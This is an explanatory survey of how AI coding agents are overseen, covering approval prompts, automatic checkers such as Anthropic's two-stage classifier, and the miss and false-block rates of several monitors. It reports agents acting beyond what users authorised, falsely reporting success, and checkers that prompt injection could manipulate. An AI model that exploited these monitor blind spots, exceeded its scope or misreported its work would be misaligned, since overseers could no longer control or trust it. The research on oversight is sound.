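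Some users already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets Claude Code's automatic check handle most work but verifies each action by hand when the agent changes live infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies personally review anything the agent sends to other people.

It is hard to decide in advance which actions should require confirmation. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents contact people, has developers flag actions such as deleting a database or transferring money. Such a list misses a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script. It also makes the agent ask about deletions that the user has just requested in exact terms, when an error is unlikely and asking adds little.

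*A2H* also has an agent ask when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold. This can catch a vague request that no list of dangerous commands would cover, but only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. If a model nearly always takes "old branches" to include remote ones, its confidence will be high and it will not ask, even when the user meant only local ones.

A separate model can also make this decision. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between running an action, asking the user and refusing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without special training, ran 27% of the actions it should have asked about and stopped to ask on 8% of those it should have run. For the trained model, Safety Sentry, both rates were about 5%. On an email service not included in its training, it ran 8% of the actions it should have asked about and stopped to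 ask on 16% of those it should have run.

Language models labelled the correct choices, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set. The rates therefore measure how closely Safety Sentry follows those labels more than how much harm it prevents.

An operator can adjust how readily Safety Sentry asks by setting a threshold. Safety Sentry assigns one probability to running the action and another to asking, and it runs the action only if the first divided by their sum exceeds the threshold. The threshold that minimised the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a customer-support system. Using a different threshold for each system comes close to the rule for asking, which multiplies the chance of an error by the loss. Under that rule, even a small doubt about which database to delete justifies a question, while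 an agent unsure which shade of blue to use should pick one without asking.

### Permission that adapts to the user

People also differ in what they want to be asked about. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to be consulted at key milestones. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask from each user's decisions.

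A user can give Hedwig fixed rules in plain language, such as never writing to a certain folder, and the surrounding program enforces them whatever the model proposes. For other actions, a statistical model (a logistic regression) computes a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the code it affects, whether it concerns security, and how often the user has approved or rejected similar changes. An action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. One that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead and appears in a summary, and below 0.20 Hedwig stops to ask. Every decision by the user adjusts the regression's weights, so repeated approvals in one part of a project lead to fewer questions there.

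The test used 11 changes to a program and two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written in an instruction file, asked about two of the four and nothing else. The permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig asked four, while Claude Code asked none. Each condition was run once, with no real users, so the results only illustrate the design.

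Learning from approvals is risky if people approve without reading, because Hedwig will then ask less often about changes that nobody has examined. Hedwig records how carefully the user reviews changes, which may help, and the fixed rules limit the damage. But Hedwig does not yet take into account whether a change is reversible, which strongly affects whether asking is worthwhile.

### Approval based on consequences

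An agent may not be able to tell from a command's text whether it should ask before running it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a routine cleanup command that deletes only generated files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the network, executes the command and records what happens. A short report then lists changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and any passwords or keys the command read. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves the command. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer.

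Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user wanted to run would secretly delete or overwrite a protected file. Each task was paired with another that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Model sees the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
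| Model also predicts the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Model also sees the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, but the model still blocked most of the safe twins because the tool's effects remained uncertain until they were observed. On a separate set of 682 programming tasks with more varied dangers, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% without approval, and 14.8% with the best of six existing systems. A typical decision took about three seconds, roughly as long as one without the report, and running the command in the isolated workspace added about half a second.

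The approver in these tests was a model, so the tests do not show how well people would use the same report. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that people also catch more errors when a prompt states what an action will do. The method also changes which actions an agent needs to ask about. Deleting files inside the workspace becomes reversible, because Caper can restore them. Payments and sent messages remain irreversible. With the network disconnected, Caper can show that a command tried to use the network, but not what would have happened next.

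### Measuring automation loss

Automation loss has several parts, including human work and delay, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A question that takes a person 30 seconds to answer can delay the job by up to an hour if the person is out at lunch. The delay is smaller if the agent has other work to do in the meantime, and it may matter little if the job was going to run overnight anyway.

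The simplest measure is the number of interruptions, but the result depends on the unit used. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the automatic check in the coding tool Cursor, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. In about 7% of chats, the user is interrupted at least once. These percentages aren't comparable, because a chat can contain many actions, most actions never reach the check, and the agent often finds another way after a block without involving anyone.

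A study can measure human time by recording how long people spend reading, answering and correcting. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, confirmation took 13% of the total time, diagnosis 9% and the agent's work the remaining 78%. Such detail is hard to get outside a laboratory, where nobody knows whether a user who took ten minutes to answer spent all that time on the question.

Companies often measure how long an agent works before it stops. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Working time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it appears less autonomous.

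The agent's reason for stopping also matters. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. Removing approval prompts would leave the other stops in place, and many of those are useful.

Users also interrupt agents. According to the same study, new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in 5% of turns. Experienced users let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions and interrupted it in about 9% of turns. They seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. This reduces waiting, but someone still has to watch and notice a problem before the agent does something irreversible.

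The last measure is the number of tasks that an agent hands back unfinished. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, when running with its automatic check, returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A run that began unattended can therefore end up waiting for its user. None of these measures includes the harm from missed errors. If an agent deletes the wrong branches without asking, it records no interruptions, waiting or unfinished tasks, but the team may lose 20 hours.

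### Do fewer questions mean more work done?

Vorwerck reports in an Anthropic article that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

The first figure is largely what one would expect from removing most of the prompts. People may also choose the mode for long jobs and keep manual approval for short or delicate ones, which would lengthen the average stretch of work even if the check had no effect. The figure is weak evidence of how much useful work the agent completed in that time.

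The 25% figure is closer to a measure of output, but it may partly reflect who chose the mode. Before August 2026 users had to turn it on, and those who did were probably more experienced, more enthusiastic about agents, or working on tasks that suit long unattended runs. If adopters already produced ten pull requests a week and others produced eight, adopters would show a 25% lead even if the mode didn't help. Anthropic does not say whether it compared people with their own earlier output or adjusted for these differences. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size, their quality or whether anyone accepted them.

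Even if the mode caused the whole increase, output grew far less than the time between interruptions did, so waiting for approval was probably not the main limit on how much these teams produced. Random assignment would give a better estimate of the effect. The change of default in August 2026 may give the next best estimate, because it moved many people who had never chosen the automatic check onto it, and Anthropic could compare their work before and after.

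## How does an automatic check of each step work, and what does it catch?

An automatic checker may compare a step with a fixed rule or a recalculated value, or use a model to judge it. Rules take little compute and are rarely wrong about the errors they cover, but they cover only a few kinds. Models can judge almost any step, but they also make mistakes.

### Fixed tests and recalculation

The simplest checkers are ordinary programs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes one for shell commands that tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program's help text lists the options used. Althoubi tried it on 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them invalid. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and blocked 10% of the valid ones. Each check typically took under three milliseconds.

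The tests for syntax and missing programs caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones. They caught exactly half because Althoubi built the test set with one of these two faults in half of the invalid commands, and a real agent's mistakes may be distributed differently. Only the options test blocked valid commands, because it rejected options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text.

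None of the tests checks whether the command is the right one. A command that deletes the team's remote branches would pass, because it is well formed, names an installed program and uses documented options.

Recalculation tests a result by working it out a second way. For example, a separate program can recompute every formula in a spreadsheet that an agent has edited. But Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders* that confirming an answer does not show that it is complete. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not reveal −2. Similarly, a test could confirm that every branch an agent deleted was old without revealing the old branches the agent overlooked.

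### Models trained to score steps

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a piece of work, rather than only the result. Developers can use the scores as rewards when they train another model, or to rank an agent's proposed actions as it works. The approach became prominent in 2023 through research on mathematics. Researchers released 800,000 human labels for steps in worked solutions, and a model they trained on such labels solved 78% of a sample of problems from a difficult mathematics test.

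Scorers trained on mathematics don't transfer well to agents. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 984 decisions from agents that use tools. For each decision, the model had to choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would get about 50% right. Four scorers trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%. Three large general models averaged 73% to 75%, and a small scorer trained on tool use averaged 78.6%.

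The small scorer's lead comes entirely from one of the four groups of tasks, where it got 86% right and none of the large models got more than 46%. Its training data included other examples from that group. All three large models did better than the small scorer on the two groups it had not trained on.

An example from the group where it led suggests why. An agent had to copy files with a tool called "cp", which resembles a standard command but accepts only files in the current folder, so the correct action was to change folders first. A model that relied on how "cp" normally works would choose the wrong action, so specialised training may mainly teach a scorer the rules of particular tools.

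When different models scored eight candidates and chose among them, those with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent's results worse than using no scorer.

In scientific work, too, *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's general model GPT-5-Mini judged steps of pure reasoning nearly as well as the paper's trained scorer, but did much worse than the scorer on steps that called a tool.

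### General language models as judges

A developer can also prompt a general language model to judge each step, which requires no training. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. Human experts had labelled each step as correct, wrong or neutral, where neutral meant reasonable exploration that made little difference.

The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same label as the experts for 81.6% of steps. But it correctly located the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, in only 65.8% of runs. One reason for the gap is that the experts also labelled later steps as wrong if they depended on an earlier mistake, so a model could miss the original error and still get credit for noticing its consequences. To stop an agent in time, a checker has to catch the original error.

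Some of the disagreement comes from unclear cases, since two experts labelling the same steps agreed only 89.1% of the time. But the two models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely were also too ready to call steps correct, and a checker with that bias misses errors.

A judge can also reject correct steps. *Reinforced Agent*, a 2026 paper by Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh at Apple, describes an experiment in which a second model reviewed an agent's tool calls before they ran. The reviewer initially rejected correct calls as incomplete because they contained no results, although the tools had not yet run. This caused unnecessary rounds of revision in 23% of cases, which an explicit instruction reduced to 8%.

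On simulated customer-service tasks, the reviewer raised the agent's average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole improvement came from telecom tasks, where success rose from 41% to 64%. Results for airline and retail tasks got slightly worse, so a checker that works well in one setting needs to be tested again in each new one.

### Before an action, after it, or only at the end

A check before an action can prevent harm, but the checker has to judge the action without seeing its result. These checks are especially useful against what Althoubi calls *silent failures*, in which an action has the wrong effect but produces no error message.

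Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and someone then adds a line near the top. The edit now overwrites the wrong lines but appears to succeed, and a later test run might not cover the damaged part of the file. In Althoubi's tests, edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, and required one exact match, never changed the wrong part of the file. If the text had changed, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again.

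A check after an action can use the actual result. In *As Expected?* (2026), an agent writes down what it expects an action to do, and a model compares this with what happened. Actions that only gather information skip the check. Telling whether an action ran is much easier than telling whether it had the intended effect. The comparison was right in 202 of 232 cases (87%) where the action had failed and changed nothing, but in only 44 of 68 (65%) where the action had run.

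Checking the actual state of a system also helps when a tool's response is ambiguous. If a request to send a customer a message times out, the message may still have been sent, and an agent that retries without checking could send it twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a program that checks whether the action took effect before it allows a retry. This substantially reduced duplicates.

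A single check at the end takes the least computation. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final checker rejected 83 of 137 incorrect runs on retail tasks (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). This cut the share of runs that ended with a false report of success from 57% to 21%. But agents completed only 40% of the tasks correctly with the checker, compared with 38% without it, because the checker rejected bad results without fixing them. A final check also comes too late to stop an irreversible action.

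### Anthropic's two-stage checker

The automatic check in Claude Code runs before an action and reserves the most expensive review for a small share of cases. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, an action goes through up to five stages:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow permission rules. The harness suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the checker.
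2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, since the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a language model that acts as a fast filter. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The model answers only yes or no, without reasoning first, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or turning off security logs, then considers exceptions and what the user authorised.
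5. If the review confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the refusal. At the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in total, a run that has no way to ask a user ends.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent's explanations could lead the checker to classify a bad action as safe, or instructions on a web page could manipulate the checker. A separate program scans tool output for such instructions before the agent receives it.

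If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, a checker without the explanations and output can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. But including them made the checker worse at judging *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the commands, which missed fewer dangerous actions than the other versions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

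Anthropic has since given the checker more information, such as the current state of the repository, which it now receives before a command that could discard unsaved changes. Fixed rules also limit what the checker can approve. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code does not automatically approve commands that it recognises as deleting critical folders.

### Fewer false blocks, more misses

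Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, which it used to measure how often the checker wrongly blocked an action. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, and the third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, data leaks |
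|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review sees only the actions that the filter has flagged, and it confirms or lifts each block. It cannot catch anything the filter missed, and every dangerous action it releases is another miss. The table's figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data leaks.

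This trade-off exists for any checker that cannot fully separate good actions from bad ones. Suppose the checker gives each action a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. A deletion the user wanted may score higher than a harmful one that resembles routine work. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more harmful actions but also blocks more acceptable ones. The checker needs better information or judgement to reduce both errors at once. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

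Accepting more misses made long unattended runs practical. A run stops or goes back to the user when it reaches the limit of twenty blocks. With the fast filter alone, false blocks would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, they would reach it after about 5,000.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is overeager and how much harm it does. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the slower review prevents about 780 false blocks for each additional miss. If a false block wastes a minute, the review saves time overall unless the average miss wastes more than 13 hours. A typical miss may waste far less time than that when a programmer is working on a copy of a project, but one that deletes a company's customer records could waste much more.

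The 17% estimate is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because the actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later. Later in 2026, outside testers deliberately looked for weaknesses in the checker. Anthropic then improved it, and its miss rate in those tests fell from 12% to 7%.

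### How much error remains after checking

A checker makes an agent more reliable only if someone or something corrects the errors it finds. Let e be the share of steps that the agent gets wrong, c the checker's catch rate, and f the share of caught errors that the agent then repairs. In N steps, the agent makes eN errors. The checker catches c × eN of them, and the agent repairs c × f × eN. Subtracting the repaired errors and dividing by N gives the error rate that remains:

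e − ecf = e(1 − cf).

The earlier estimate for an agent with a reviewer assumed that every caught error was repaired (f = 1), but real agents often repair far fewer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it 49% of the time on average, with a range from 24% to 76%.

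The next table applies the formula to an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

| Catch rate (c) | Share repaired (f) | Error left per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | – | 1.00% | 37% |
| 20% | 75% | 0.85% | 43% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.80% | 45% |
| 80% | 49% | 0.61% | 54% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.20% | 82% |

Better repair makes little difference when the checker catches few errors and much more when it catches many, because the agent can repair only the errors that are caught. The formula treats an error that is caught but not repaired as if it had been missed, although in practice the harness could stop the run and alert a person.

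The formula also assumes that false alarms do no damage. If the agent responds to a false alarm by changing something that was right, the checker creates a new error. Let g be the share of correct steps spoiled in this way. The remaining error is then

e(1 − cf) + (1 − e)g.

One reviewer that Ta and colleagues tested corrected 36.8% of the agent's wrong answers and spoiled 11.7% of its right ones, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about three to one. That ratio alone doesn't show whether a reviewer helps, because most agents produce many more right answers than wrong ones. With these correction and spoiling rates, the reviewer would reduce total errors only if the agent was wrong more than 24% of the time. The agent in these tests was wrong less often than that, yet its accuracy improved slightly, so the two rates may come from a different mix of cases.

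### How much the check itself adds

A company that adds a checker often improves the agent's instructions and tools at the same time, so it is hard to know which change caused any improvement. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tried to separate these effects in an agent made by Leni, a company that Dastidar founded and runs. The test used 400 spreadsheet tasks, and a task counted as a success only if every cell in the answer was exactly right.

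The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to edit and save a spreadsheet. A separate program, LibreOffice, recalculated the formulas, and another program read back the values. A small model trained for this job then checked the values against the task. If this checker flagged a problem, Opus tried to fix it and the checker ran again, for at most two rounds.

| Configuration | Tasks completed correctly |
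|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's instructions and tools, including self-checking | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation check as well | 91.25% |

The full system gained 11 points over the model alone, but the recalculation check accounted for only 1.5 of them. To isolate the check's effect, Dastidar compared two versions of the system with the same model, tools and working environment, one with the check and one without. The version with the check completed six more tasks, which matches the number of spreadsheets that the checker flagged and the agent then repaired.

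The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets it examined contained an error. It flagged 8 of these and no correct ones, so its catch rate was 8 out of 40, or 0.20. The agent repaired 6 of the 8, so f = 0.75. Before any repairs, the error rate was 40 out of 397, or 10.1%. The formula gives

10.1% × (1 − 0.20 × 0.75) = 8.6%,

a reduction of 1.5 points, as Dastidar measured. The agreement is not independent evidence for the formula, since all the numbers come from the same 397 tasks. Here e is also the error rate for a whole task rather than a single step, so the result does not show how much the check would help over a long chain of steps.

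The 20% catch rate is far below the 89% that Anthropic reported for planted commands. Those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas this agent had already checked its own spreadsheets and had probably removed many of the easier errors. The 20% estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%.

The division of the gain between the check and the rest of the system is more certain than the total gain. The result for the model alone came from a public leaderboard rather than a run in the company's own setup, and Dastidar warns that differences of less than about three points between runs are unreliable. The six repairs are easier to trust because Dastidar could trace them to particular tasks within one run.

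The same counts show that catching more errors would have helped more than repairing more of the errors the checker reported. If the agent had repaired every reported error, it would have completed two more tasks, or half a point. If the checker had caught every error and the agent had still repaired three-quarters of them, the agent would have completed 24 more tasks, or six points.

When Dastidar replaced the small checker with the same larger Opus model that had edited the spreadsheets, successful repairs fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to justify its own work, but the small checker also had special training for the task. The experiment did not include a large model from another company, which would have helped to separate the effect of independence from that of training.

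## Why do automatic checkers miss errors?

The gap between Anthropic's 89% catch rate and Dastidar's 20% comes partly from how obvious the errors were. A checker can also miss an error because it lacks information, its test is wrong, or it has the same blind spots as the agent. Even a checker that misses few errors will let some through if the agent retries until something passes.

### Missing information

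*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each also faced 244 cases of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. An answer key for each task listed the objects the agent was allowed to change, and an action that targeted anything else counted as out of scope.

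All the out-of-scope actions came from the operations tasks, where the checkers made these errors:

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's checker, for example, blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

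In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this rule. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. When a request named its target directly, the agents almost never went out of scope.

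The researchers then added the missing rule to each request. One such rule was that the agent may delete only files that belong to a certain person and project. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again but did not run any of those actions.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, rule added | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
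| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding the rule reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter or looser threshold only exchanges one for the other. (The miss rates for the original requests differ from those in the first table because the checkers decided afresh, and their decisions vary.)

More capable models did not reliably help. When the researchers sent the original requests to a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also raised false blocks in the prompt-injection cases from 23 to 134 out of 224.

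Giving the checker more facts about the objects didn't make up for the missing rules either. In a separate test, nine models used the same procedure to judge the actions and missed 58% of the out-of-scope ones. When they also had tool outputs and details such as each object's owner, they missed 59%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the user has limited the task to their own files. Once the requests included the rules, adding the same facts reduced misses from 9% to 1%.

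Tool outputs mattered most for checking job cancellations, because a command that contains only a job's number doesn't show who owns the job. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when given only the rule, and 4% when also given tool outputs. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive tool outputs, so it cannot identify some targets.

Codex's checker also approved some actions that it had identified as unauthorised. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules added, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. It rated 46 of these as high-risk and blocked them all. It rated the other 30 as medium-risk and approved 16 of them, nearly always mentioning that the effects were limited or reversible.

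The rules also changed what the agents did. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 operations tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules in the requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. Telling an agent what it may change can therefore prevent errors that a checker would otherwise have to catch.

However, the researchers took these rules from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Few users would write such good rules, and the study did not test partial or mistaken ones. The samples are also small for two of the products. With 13 misses in 24 actions, Claude Code's true miss rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the products.

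These results are compatible with the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment because the two studies tested different things. A checker could often recognise the danger of Anthropic's planted commands from the command itself. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the limits of their tasks vague, and tested whether a checker would stop ordinary-looking work that crossed an unstated limit. A human reviewer other than the user wouldn't have known the limit either. A checker that doesn't know the limit can only guess or ask, so the 89% is a poor guide to how well it will handle a vague request to "clean up old branches".

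### Tests that are wrong

Tests are a common way to check code because they are quick to run, but they can be wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AuraForge* with 347 programming tasks based on security flaws that developers had found and fixed in real projects. In each task, an agent had to rewrite a feature that had been removed from a project, without being told about the flaw. The researchers then judged the agents' code with two sets of security tests, one written by the projects' developers and the other generated by a system called AuraForge using a language model.

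The comparison covered 2,450 solutions that worked as intended, of which 1,815 were vulnerable and 635 were secure. Both sets of tests caught slightly more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions. But the human-written tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the generated tests. The researchers traced each wrong verdict to its cause:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human-written tests | Generated tests |
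|---|---|---|
| **Secure code rejected** | **106** | **18** |
| Test required a detail of the original fix | 68 | 4 |
| Test required protection against a different weakness | 9 | 5 |
| Other causes, such as unreliable measurements | 29 | 9 |
| **Vulnerable code accepted** | **30** | **25** |
| Test tried only one input or route | 23 | 11 |
| Test could not detect the vulnerable behaviour | 7 | 14 |

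A flaw in Keras, a machine-learning library, shows how a test can reject secure code. Loading a model file could run harmful code hidden in the file. The developers fixed this by refusing such files, and their test requires an error message containing the words "arbitrary code execution". One agent's solution refused the file with a different message, and another loaded it in a restricted way that could not run the code. Both solutions were secure but failed the test. The generated tests instead put harmless code in a file and checked whether it ran, so both solutions passed.

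The error-monitoring service Sentry had a flaw that let an attacker take over another person's account. The developers' test ran the attack only as a logged-out user. Four of the agents' solutions passed because they checked that the user was logged in, but they didn't check that the user owned the account, so any logged-in user could still take over someone else's.

Some of the generated tests hid the flaw by replacing part of the program with a simulated version. For example, a flaw that arises when a program follows a redirect to another web address will not show up if the simulated connection never follows redirects.

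The comparison probably favours the generated tests. Developers write this kind of test to stop a flaw from returning to their own code, not to judge every other way of writing the feature. The researchers also assumed a verdict was correct whenever both sets of tests agreed, which happened for 2,271 solutions, and ran real attacks only on the other 179. If both sets missed a flaw, the solution counted as secure, so the true miss rates may be higher.

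The people who wrote both sets also knew which flaw to look for. An agent that tests its own new code does not. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents series of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents reported a request as finished when their own tests passed, but these tests barely reduced the chance of a hidden mistake. If an agent misunderstands a request, it may well build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

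### Blind spots shared with the agent

A model that checks its own work is more lenient if it does so in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for software problems and then rate whether the fixes were correct. They measured how often a randomly chosen working fix would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The figure was 99% when the model rated the fixes in a new conversation, where they appeared as text supplied by the user. It fell to 92% when the model rated a fix in its next reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply.

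The conversation's structure affected the bias much more than what the model was told about the author. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the fix made little difference, and allowing more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Developers can largely avoid the bias by starting a new conversation for the check. But they may not notice it if they test a self-checking agent on another model's code, because the score for rating other models' fixes stayed at 99%.

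A new conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. This gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

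Besides shared blind spots, self-checking may have helped so little because some models already check their work as they answer. One recent family of models showed signs of this in 96% of its answers, which leaves less for a second check to find. The study also used short problems and downloadable models, so the gain may differ for the strongest agents on long tasks.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews of 30 programs and documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced, containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than combining different ones. The experiment was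 small, a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Claude's results varied widely between runs.

A check by a different model isn't necessarily reliable. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review their own and each other's code, with permission to write and run tests. Each model saw 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct solutions to the same requests. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

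This was a hard test because the agents had already submitted these solutions as finished, and their own checks had probably removed the easier mistakes. But a reviewer in a real system has to find the same kind of mistake. Some errors also mislead many models at once. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of one model's wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems convinced at least six of eight model judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that using models from different families makes their errors less correlated but does not eliminate shared errors.

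A developer therefore cannot assume that a checker from another company will catch what the agent misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, recommends measuring how far the two models' errors overlap. One way is to collect the agent's real mistakes and count how many the checker accepts. An overall accuracy score can hide the overlap, since a checker may be good at catching mistakes the agent never makes.

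### Retrying until the checker accepts

Suppose an agent keeps producing new answers until a checker accepts one. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, b the checker's false-block rate and m its miss rate. Each attempt has four possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability p(1 − b).
- The answer is right and the checker rejects it, with probability pb.
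- The answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)m.
- The answer is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − m).

A rejected answer leads to another attempt, so only the two accepted outcomes can end the process. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)m].

With p = 0.6, b = 0.05 and m = 0.2, the checker accepts a right answer on 57% of attempts and a wrong one on 8%. About 88% of accepted answers are therefore right (0.57 / 0.65).

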